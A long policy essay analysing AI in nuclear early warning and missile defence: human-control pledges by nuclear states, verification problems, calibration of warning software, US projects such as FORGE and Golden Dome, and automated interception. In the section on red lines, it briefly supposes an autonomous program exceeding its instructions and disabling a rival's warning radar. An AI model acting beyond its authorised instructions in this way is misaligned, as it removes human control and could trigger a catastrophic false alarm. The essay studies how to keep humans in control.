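The American pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions began as a minor item. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting it at the White House in mid-2021. Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had more important concerns.

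The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements on human control of nuclear weapons from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The wording differs most on whether people must control only the decision to use the weapons or also the information that leads to it.

| Statement | Words used | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Information behind it |
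|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
| US Congress, Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Yes, in carrying it out | No |
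| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | By implication | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Yes, in general terms | Unclear |
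| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France much broader than the one by Biden and Xi. Under the Biden-Xi wording, software could assess the warning, give a confidence level and recommend a strike, as long as a person then made the decision. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the statement with China was simpler and less expansive than the American policy. He described it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting, not an agreement, but he still counted it as a win.

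Even the broader pledge allows much automation. McGuire thinks it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as a ban on AI in NC3, and he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning. He reads the pledge as covering the decision to use nuclear weapons, which must stay with the president. But the Nuclear Posture Review also promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing" that decision, and a warning crew's confidence rating seems clearly to be such an action.

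Depp and Scharre ask whether it would be enough for a person to hand the president a recommendation that an algorithm produced, or whether someone must first understand the data and reach their own judgement. They also ask how software should describe what it detects. A program that spots a missile taking on fuel could report "fueling", which might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, or "preparing to launch", which is already a conclusion. In the second case, the software has made part of the judgement even though a human is still in the loop.

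One proposed safeguard, modelled on dual phenomenology, would require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data to agree. This would help against a fault in one program, but much less if both programs had learned from similar simulations.

The American wording changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the 2026 version omits the quoted words. The new version can be read as broader, because people must be involved in informing the president whether or not an action is critical, or as weaker, because one officer who briefs the president might satisfy it. The Trump administration presumably meant to repeat the old policy, but officials could defend either reading.

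Section 1638 carries more legal weight than a statement to a conference, but it is narrower. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's decisions. A launch officer must therefore still act, but the principle would not prevent faulty software from misinforming the president.

The Chinese and Russian statements are vaguer. The sentence in China's white paper refers to weapons systems and to preventing "unauthorized actions", so it would not address an authorised launch based on a false alarm. Russia promises that human judgement will have a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", which could include early warning or could mean only that the leadership gives the launch order.

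Pakistan went further than its comment suggests when it joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The document repeats the language about informing and executing decisions. According to Kimball, a US draft of a 2023 political declaration on military AI also included this language on nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't.

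The UN General Assembly has asked for more than most of these governments have promised. Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. Kimball quotes it as asking that nuclear command, control and communications systems with AI in them "remain subject to human control and oversight", which covers the whole system, including the parts that assess a warning. The resolution also asks states to declare that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly cannot compel states to comply, and the resolution leaves each state to write its own policy.

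Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether it covers assessing a warning, which is hardly a "major military action". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

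### One definition for both sides

Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed ways to make such promises more precise. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings, presents an American and a Chinese view side by side. Sisson and Jiang had both taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

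Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different level of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson similarly proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure.

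A cyberattack of this kind could cause a false alarm if officers in a crisis took the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, as NORAD was once prepared to do. If an autonomous program exceeded its instructions and disabled a warning radar, the country that lost the radar would have to decide within minutes whether its rival had ordered the cyberattack. Even if states kept every promise about the launch decision, a person would still be judging evidence that a malfunctioning machine had created.

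Jiang's hotline for AI incidents is meant to let one government tell the other, in such a case, that an operation was accidental or that it was still investigating. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing US-China military hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and The Straits Times quotes her view that Beijing may take days to decide how to respond. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel later in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Freeman is right, the channel could help to settle an incident that unfolds over a week but would be of little use during a missile's half-hour flight.

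Agreeing on a definition may be just as hard. The dialogue that produced these proposals also produced Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, for which the American and Chinese experts wrote separate lists. The lists help each side understand what the other means, but don't commit them to a shared meaning. Russia opposes any use of "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. The objection is convenient for Russia, but it is also correct, and Jiang's proposal is an attempt to answer it.

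### Weapons that fall outside the promises

A shared definition would also have to settle what counts as a decision to use a nuclear weapon. Depp and Scharre point out that a person who fires a missile has decided to strike. Sending a nuclear-armed drone on patrol is different because the drone could come back, and a fault on board or a lost radio link could matter before anyone had decided to attack. They want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines that can return. Vaddi describes a case in which a president approves one broad option and autonomous weapons then strike many targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear weapons of this kind, but the words "human control over the decision" would permit them.

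The pledges also do not cover interceptors. In the 1980s, during US work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. A person can meet that standard in a missile's midcourse phase but can hardly do so in its boost phase, unless "appropriate level" meant an operator who had approved the defence's use in advance.

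In early 2026 the Pentagon had a related disagreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* describes it as a conflict over Claude's safety guardrails and predicts similar ones elsewhere. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic argued the technology was not ready for fully autonomous weapons, rather than opposing them on principle. He thinks a permanent ban would be unworkable for the military, but favours a firm line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

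Anyone who objects to autonomy only because it is unreliable will find it hard to rule out automatic missile defence. When there is no time to wait for a person, a less reliable machine may still be better than no shot. Tests against real missiles could also show when the software had become good enough to fire interceptors, but no test could show this for software that decides whether to retaliate, because nobody has a real nuclear attack to test it on. Someone could therefore accept automatic interception and still insist that a person decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

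### Whether anyone could check

No outsider can currently verify that a state keeps any of these promises. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military a "well-kept secret". Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what software runs in a command centre. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, proposed in May that American and Chinese experts begin working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations.

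From the public record, it is debatable whether states have made commitments at all. The Arms Control Association counts their statements as commitments or announcements. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that governments have easily disavowed AI that launches nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Both descriptions are fair if "formal" means a treaty or something close to one.

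Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their systems. One would physically separate early-warning AI from launch authority, and another would bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. He also wants states to report regularly to an international group of experts. In his September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also calls for independent audits.

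A physical gap is probably the easiest of these to inspect, because an inspector can trace a cable. But governments would have to admit inspectors to some of their most secret sites, and technicians could reconnect the cable or change the software after the inspectors left. The gap would also only prevent a machine from launching by itself. An officer could still read a false warning on a screen and telephone the president.

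Perry World House is more hopeful about an agreement, because militaries absorb new technology slowly and the terms need not be out of date within months. Much AI also comes from private companies, so some of the standards and tests for it are already public. These would help diplomats more in writing an agreement than in checking compliance, since a public test of a commercial model does not show which model a warning centre uses or how much its crew relies on it.

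In April 2023 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to deny funds to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre see an advantage in such a law, because a future president could not drop it without Congress. American lawmakers, who have access to classified budgets and programmes, could also check for violations better than a foreign government could, although China would still have to trust their findings.

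The promise to keep launch decisions in human hands may not need much checking, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. AI Frontiers argues that an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such authority. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch. The promise to keep people involved in assessing warnings has no such support. A crew with three minutes to report has a strong incentive to accept the software's answer, and even an inspector in the room could not easily tell whether the officer who confirmed that answer had judged the evidence or only repeated what was on the screen.

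## The case for letting machines assess the warning

Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the January 2025 debate, also worries about how little time there is, but she sees this as a reason to give software more of the work. Every minute a crew spends working out what is in the air leaves the president less time to decide. Breaking Defense quotes her hope that AI can "expand the decision space for the human decision maker". She called this "an optimization question", in which computers and people each do what they do best.

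Her argument depends on the crew spending much of its three minutes on tasks with a right answer, which software could finish in seconds. Some of the work is still manual. Breaking Defense describes operations centres where staff officers type in information or relay it by secure telephone, and some nuclear command systems used floppy disks until 2019. An officer copying numbers isn't exercising judgement, so automating that task doesn't reduce the role of human judgement.

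Hays adds that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conference calls with more people. That would matter if key advisers have often joined too late or not at all, as Blair reported.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, gave the idea official support. In autumn 2024 he argued that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". According to Saltini and colleagues, he told Congress in a 2025 statement that AI was "central" to modernising NC3, where it would process data, share information with allies and support decisions. He also promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority.

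Cotton and Mineiro want slightly different things. Mineiro wants leaders to have longer to think, while "decision advantage" usually means deciding faster or better than an opponent. A president who uses the time saved to think longer can't also use it to decide sooner.

### From a bright point to a warning

An infrared satellite repeatedly scans the Earth and records bright points. Software must first work out which points belong to the same moving object. It estimates the object's position and speed from the first few points, predicts where the next one should appear, and adds a new point to the track if it is close enough to the prediction. A simple test is to accept the point when *r*/*σ* is less than about 3, where *r* is the gap and *σ* is the typical error. A rising missile should leave a long, smooth track, while sunlight glinting off clouds will often leave a short or erratic one.

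The next task is to classify the object. A machine-learning classifier considers many features together, such as speed, shape and altitude, instead of checking each measurement against a fixed threshold. Engineers train it on old tracks that people have labelled real or false, and the training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. It might then reject an object whose speed and brightness are each normal for a missile but not in combination. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a further check that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

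If a radar also reports something, the software extends the satellite's track forward to see whether both sensors are following the same object. It can then combine their evidence:

odds of a missile after both reports = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂.

Each *L* is how many times more likely that sensor's reading is if the object is a missile than if it is not. Multiplying them is correct only if the sensors err independently. The software also calculates each missile's path, its likely point of impact and the time left.

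Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. If a hot spot stays in the same part of the image wherever the satellite points, for instance, the detector is probably broken. This may be the most valuable use of AI in nuclear warning, because technical failures have caused several false alarms and engineers can create as many examples of broken sensors as they need. Hays rates routine sensor monitoring as low-risk, but puts opaque threat assessment that shortens human decision time in his highest risk category.

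Software that combines sensor data can still fail if all the data are wrong in the same way. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of the training tape that someone loaded into an American warning computer in November 1979. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining them would almost certainly have reported an attack. Discovering the mistake required information from outside those data. A program could check whether its input came from live sensors, but only if a designer had anticipated that problem.

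### What a confidence score means

The software's last step is to attach a confidence score to its answer. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks with a score of 0.9 turn out to be missiles. To test this, engineers run the program on cases with known answers and group the cases by score. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* cases, has an average score of *s*ₖ, and contains a share *a*ₖ of real missiles, then

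calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ|.

A score can have zero calibration error and still not be useful. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the US Space Force sees about 1,200 false events for every real one. At that rate, a program that gave every track the same score, 1 in 1,201, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a missile.

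Lin points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against a known right answer. Crews usually learn whether a detected object was a missile, but whenever the question has been whether a nuclear missile attack was under way, the answer has been no. That record can show that a program's scores are too high. If a program gave ten separate alarms a 50 per cent chance each of being an attack, and it was calibrated, the chance of all ten being false would be about 1 in 1,000. But the record can't show that the scores would be high enough in a real attack.

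Even a well-tested estimate of the chance that a track is a missile can become badly wrong when a war begins, because missiles then make up a larger share of the tracks. Suppose that in peacetime there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, and the software gives a track a 1 per cent chance of being a missile. The evidence must then be about 12 times more likely to come from a missile than from a false track. In a mass attack with as many real tracks as false ones, the same evidence would mean a 92 per cent chance. If a filter set in peacetime still hid tracks with this evidence, most of the tracks it hid would be missiles.

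Designers could correct the scores by changing the share of tracks assumed to be real. But someone would have to enter into the program that an attack might have begun, which is what the crew is using the program to help find out.

No one has been able to check the crew's own ratings of none, medium or high against an attack either. But those ratings are obviously rough, while a president who hears "94 per cent" may assume that someone has measured it.

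### Requested, tested and in use

Several American projects would automate parts of this work, though companies and officials often describe planned software in similar terms to software that already exists.

| Software | Purpose | Furthest stage clearly on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning | Remove false tracks from missile-warning satellite data | Tested in a proof of concept by 2023 |
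| FORGE mission data processing | Process data from missile-warning satellites | In use since 23 September 2025 |
| Advanced Object Classification 1.1 | Identify objects in a missile's midcourse phase | Request for information, 2025 |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combine sensor data and intelligence on space and missile threats | Request for proposals, September 2026 |

Northrop Grumman's false-track software has the best published results. It examines dozens of features of each track, and in a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* puts the figure at 70 per cent. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with 1,200 false events for each real one, so only five or six are real. Almost all of what the Space Force calls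 false alarms are tracks that an operator dismisses, not reports of an attack. With the software, operators would still see between 240 and 360 false tracks for each real one.

Finding no discarded missiles among 100,000 tracks is reassuring only if enough of the tracks were real. If they had the same mix as in daily operations, only about 83 were real events. With no misses in 83 cases, the true miss rate for missiles could still be as high as 3.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The researchers may well have included more real events, but Sodders doesn't give the number.

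Software that only marks doubtful tracks is safer than software that hides them, because a person can catch a mistake, but it saves less work. Sodders describes a program that reduces the number of false events shown to operators. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the system would flag a track as probably not a missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Stengel also said that engineers would train the system on new foreign weapons as they appeared. Until they do, it may be least reliable on those new weapons, which worry planners most.

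Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025. It is unclear whether the Space Force has put it into service, and in November 2026 Agahi was still describing what it could do "if successful".

FORGE is in use. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted the new processing software, and praised its speed, accuracy and automation without mentioning AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), claimed that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and can detect stealthier threats sooner. SciTec had announced ten days earlier that it intended to be bought by another company, so it had a reason to make its technology sound up to date, and the phrase could cover anything from a small classifier to most of the system. If FORGE is as sensitive as SciTec claims, it may also produce more false tracks, since more sensitive sensors do so, according to Stengel.

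The Missile Defense Agency wants to use machine learning to help distinguish warheads from decoys and other countermeasures. MeriTalk's *MDA Seeks Input to Enhance Threat Identification Software* reports that the new software would run on the upgraded early warning radars without hardware changes. Those radars also report attacks on North America, so a classifier bought for missile defence could influence nuclear warning. Engineers could update the classifier's threat database without rebuilding the software, which would make it quicker to adapt but could tempt them to test each change less thoroughly.

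The most ambitious project is also the least developed. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a tool that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports. The unit's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires output within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The output would go to a display for people and directly to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Military Times links the project to the difficulty of defending against missiles and drones in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran. The request doesn't mention nuclear retaliation.

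The Unit wants each alert to include a confidence score, transparent reasoning and a record of its data sources. The same alerts would have to support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated process. Using the same alerts for all three is convenient for a buyer, but each use needs a different standard of proof. An analyst can question a score of 0.8, whereas an automated process needs a threshold that someone chose in advance. The design would not stop a commander from switching between modes when time was short.

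According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026), companies will demonstrate their tools in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. Because the test environment is unclassified, the demonstrations will reveal little about how well a tool handles the classified intelligence it would have to combine once deployed.

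Any of this software would be hard to certify for nuclear use. Hays describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even in a crisis or under attack. Retraining a program changes it, so engineers would have to repeat at least some of the tests each time. Hays also warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data. He writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

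### Whether the president gets the saved minutes

On Blair's timeline, faster assessment could save at most about three minutes. If software did the crew's work in seconds, the conference call could begin around minute one instead of minute four, and the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. But the president would gain all three minutes only if the crew did not check the software, since any time they spent checking would reduce the time left to decide.

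The gain could matter more in an attack from a nearby submarine. Even with a five-minute launch sequence, the president would have no time to think after the briefing, so saving three minutes would give the president three minutes to think.

Software can't speed up radar confirmation, because the missile must first rise over the radar's horizon. Confirmation would still come between minutes ten and fifteen, while the briefing would end at minute seven. A president who used the extra time to wait for radar would be better off. But if everyone on the call expected a decision soon after the briefing, the president might decide earlier and on weaker evidence. Hays warns that automation could speed up the process so much that it bypasses the sensors needed to confirm the first report.

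Mineiro's argument is more convincing if the software stops false alarms before they reach the president. The crew may not have time to trace the cause of even a typical false alarm, but a program that found a broken sensor in ten seconds could let them dismiss many such alarms themselves. This would be much better than giving the president three more minutes to decide, because the president would have no decision to make.

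Procedure, not software, determines whether people use any saved time to think. Official statements don't suggest that they will. Cotton told Congress that AI would "enable and accelerate" human decisions, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants insights "fast enough to drive operational decisions". Commanders who believe that their opponent is also getting faster have a reason to use the saved time to act sooner. Hays wants designers to put resilience and the quality of decisions first. A more direct way to protect the time would be a rule against asking the president for a decision before the radar has had time to confirm the attack, although for a missile from a nearby submarine this might mean giving up launch on warning.

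Another objection is that a summary already contains a judgement. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would still make the decision, but could base it only on the machine's output. Hays is concerned about a less obvious influence, because software that sorts and ranks information changes how leaders see the situation even if it recommends nothing.

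Presidents have never seen the raw data. A general's briefing is also a summary, and the general decides what to leave out. The physicist Richard Garwin complained that the existing warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". The advantage of a human summary is that the president can ask the general what else might explain the warning, and a second command post may disagree. Software that showed its reasoning and sources, as the Defense Innovation Unit has requested, would recover some of that advantage, but reading the reasoning would use up some of the time the software had saved.

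Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI help show where the argument works. They include low stakes, enough time for people to review the output, a clear ground truth, and a system that keeps working if the AI fails. Finding faulty sensors and removing false tracks meet most of these criteria, at least if operators can still see what the software rejected. Telling the president that an attack is under way fails the criteria for stakes, review time and ground truth.

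### An algorithm that argues against the alarm

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), the nuclear policy specialist Jaganath Sankaran distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time from the stress of knowing that a mistake could kill millions. He thinks the warning system already deals with the first kind of stress quite well, and that AI may only make the system slightly faster. To help with the second, he proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack is happening and present that case to the people in charge.

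Sankaran wants restraint to depend less on having the right officer on duty. His models of restraint are Petrov and Perroots, who both doubted that war was coming when the evidence seemed to point to it. An official American review later called Perroots's 1983 decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had acted on instinct without understanding how dangerous the situation was.

One proposal is to train an algorithm on past false alarms. With no real attack for comparison, it would learn what false alarms look like but not how they differ from an attack, and it might dismiss any warning as false. It would work better as a very fast checklist of known causes of false alarms. It could check whether the sun was at the wrong angle, whether a country had announced a rocket launch, or whether the data came from a live sensor. None of these checks requires an example of nuclear war. However,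 the algorithm would need sources of information separate from the ones that raised the alarm, or it would rely on the same bad data.

The algorithm could also make an alarm more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds a harmless explanation for 90 per cent of false alarms but also, wrongly, for 10 per cent of real attacks. In the earlier example, an attack reported by two independent sensors on an ordinary day had a 26 per cent chance of being real. That chance falls to about 4 per cent if the algorithm finds an explanation and rises to about 76 per cent if it finds none. If those numbers were reliable, officers would be right to take the lack of an explanation seriously, but nobody can measure how often the algorithm would wrongly find one for a real attack. The algorithm is also most likely to find no explanation for a false alarm when the cause is new, which is when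 people most need an argument for restraint.

An algorithm that assesses warnings should report which explanations it has tested and ruled out, and should not raise its score just because it has found no explanation. Such an algorithm suits the decision to retaliate, where wrongly holding back is the less harmful mistake. It is much less suitable for a crew with interceptors to fire, because a few seconds of unjustified doubt could lead to the loss of a city.

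## The case for automatic response, in defence and in retaliation

After software has assessed a warning, people must still act on it. Some officials and analysts would automate that step too, whether for interception or for retaliation. In automatic interception, a missile defence system fires without a person approving each shot. In automatic retaliation, a machine launches nuclear weapons after an attack, or clears people to launch them. A mistaken retaliation would do far more harm than a mistaken interception, so a good argument for automating interception may not justify automating retaliation.

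### How long a person would have

Interception in the boost phase, while a missile's engines are still burning, leaves the least time. If an ICBM's engines burn for four minutes, the defence has 240 seconds, and on Blair's timeline about 60 of them pass before a satellite detects the exhaust. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose that software needs 30 seconds to establish a track and work out where to aim. Suppose also that the nearest interceptor is 600 kilometres away and averages 5 kilometres a second, so that it needs 120 seconds to arrive. That leaves 30 seconds for a person to decide, which is enough to press a button but not to investigate anything. In general,

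time to decide = *B* − *D* − *C* − *R*/*v*,

where *B* is the burn time, *D* the time to detection, *C* the computing time, *R* the distance and *v* the interceptor's average speed. A seven-minute burn would leave three and a half minutes. With a three-minute burn, the interceptor would arrive 30 seconds too late even if nobody stopped to think.

A defence could gain more time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. Each second of waiting shortens an interceptor's reach by 5 kilometres, and the area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. On the same assumptions, the number of satellites would have to grow as follows to cover the same area.

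| Engine burn | Reach with no wait | Satellites needed with a 30-second wait | Satellites needed with a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 450 km | 2.3 times as many | 9 times as many |
| 4 minutes | 750 km | 1.6 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| 7 minutes | 1,650 km | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times as many |

This estimate is rough because it ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. But it suggests that human approval is possible, though expensive, at least against slow-burning missiles. An enemy who knew this would have a good reason to build faster-burning missiles.

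### Which interceptor for which missile

In a large attack, the defence must also decide which interceptor to send at which missile. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that an interceptor in orbit has a single shot. It can reach a missile only if its orbit brings it close enough during the burn. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, each within range of several interceptors, and some of the apparent launches might be decoys or debris.

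If missile *j* would do damage *V*ⱼ, and interceptor *i* would hit it with probability *h*ᵢⱼ, the defence wants the assignment that minimises

expected damage = Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *h*ᵢⱼ),

where the product covers only the interceptors sent at that missile, and the misses are independent. Taking the best available shot first can give a poor answer. Suppose interceptor A has an 80 per cent chance against missile 1 and a 70 per cent chance against missile 2, while B has 70 per cent against missile 1 and 10 per cent against missile 2. Sending A at missile 1 leaves B with a nearly hopeless shot, and the defence can expect 0.9 hits. If A takes missile 2 instead, it can expect 1.4.

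There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten missiles, one to each, and the best assignment changes as satellites move and engines burn out. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot", which seems right for a mass attack.

People would still have to decide in advance how many interceptors to hold back for a second wave, and how to weigh a threat to a city against one to a missile field. These instructions would be hard to apply in the boost phase, because a missile's point of impact keeps moving forward until its engines stop.

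### Golden Dome and the choice of mode

The United States will have to settle these questions for Golden Dome. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The current plan is narrower, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs the programme, said on 17 September 2026 that the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on the country's leaders.

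The Pentagon plans to finish a first stage of Golden Dome by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and a second by 2035 with newer technology such as directed energy. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing midcourse defence in Alaska, some shorter-range batteries, and extra protection for Washington and STRATCOM.

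Boost-phase interceptors are further off. Twelve companies passed the first of four tests in August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein says he will decide on production only after the last test, and only if the interceptors are affordable. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the whole executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten years.

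On 14 September Guetlein said that control of the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reported that he had said a month earlier that operators should be able to choose any level of automation "from none to fully automated". AI would combine the sensor data, pick an interceptor for each threat and check whether it had hit.

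A good reason to vary the level of automation is that the same alarm is much more likely to be real in a severe crisis than on an ordinary day. A firing rule that would normally be reckless could therefore be sensible in a crisis.

But a decapitation attack is meant to be a surprise, so it would probably arrive while the system was in its peacetime mode. A midcourse defence against an ICBM might still leave time for a person to approve the shots, but a defence against a missile from a nearby submarine, or one that intercepts in the boost phase, might not. Guetlein could keep some defences on automatic all the time, but then a person would no longer control every shot in peacetime.

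Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and work in the industry that would build it, yet they complain that Guetlein's account leaves out who moves the "slider". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system should refuse to engage by itself, and what happens when an enemy learns what triggers the change to automatic operation. An enemy who knew the trigger could set it off deliberately and then launch decoys to use up the interceptors. An operator can move the slider, but somebody more senior has to judge whether a foreign government is about to attack, and nobody has any practice at making that political judgement. The decision to go automatic may also be the last one a person makes before firing begins.

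They draw on three cases in which the problem arose after detection. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired at it, and it killed three soldiers. In the Red Sea, warships stopped hundreds of drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, but with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. These cases support their demand for clear rules more than they support automation. The commanders at Langley had over two weeks, so speed wasn't their problem. The warships won every engagement, so they needed a cheaper way to stop drones rather than a faster one. At Tower 22, software that couldn't tell the two drones apart might have fired at the friendly one,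 and Patriot batteries made similar mistakes in 2003.

Advocates of automatic response take Israel's Home Front Command as their model. It can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement, using rules that officials wrote in advance and have tested against thousands of real launches. However, a false siren only sends people to a shelter, and Golden Dome's operators will not have thousands of real ICBM attacks to test their rules against.

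Gopalaswamy and Dant also searched the contract awards and found none for the rule that would connect sensor to interceptor, or for a test to prove that rule. Work on the data link between them has begun. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said that the first large-scale tests checked software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages". The system needs a fast data link, but that link doesn't determine when the system may fire.

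### Firing at a launch that is not an attack

An interceptor fired at a false track in empty space does little harm, but one fired at a real rocket that isn't attacking anyone could do a great deal. In its first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an ICBM. A boost-phase defence has to act before a missile's engines stop. Until then the missile's range isn't fixed, so a test missile heading in the same direction as a real attack would be hard to tell from one.

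Suppose that a fully automatic Golden Dome destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher, perhaps with a crew on board. China would have to work out whether a weapon in orbit had hit the rocket, over or near Chinese territory, by accident or as the start of an attack. The presence of other American weapons in orbit would make this harder. On the day that Guetlein described his control system, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said publicly that the United States has space control weapons in orbit. A Chinese officer who saw an American satellite fire might not know whether its target was a missile or a Chinese satellite.

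Ground-based interceptors could cause a similar problem. One fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would climb roughly towards Russia, and an infrared satellite could mistake its exhaust for an ICBM's. Russia made that kind of mistake in 1995 with a Norwegian research rocket.

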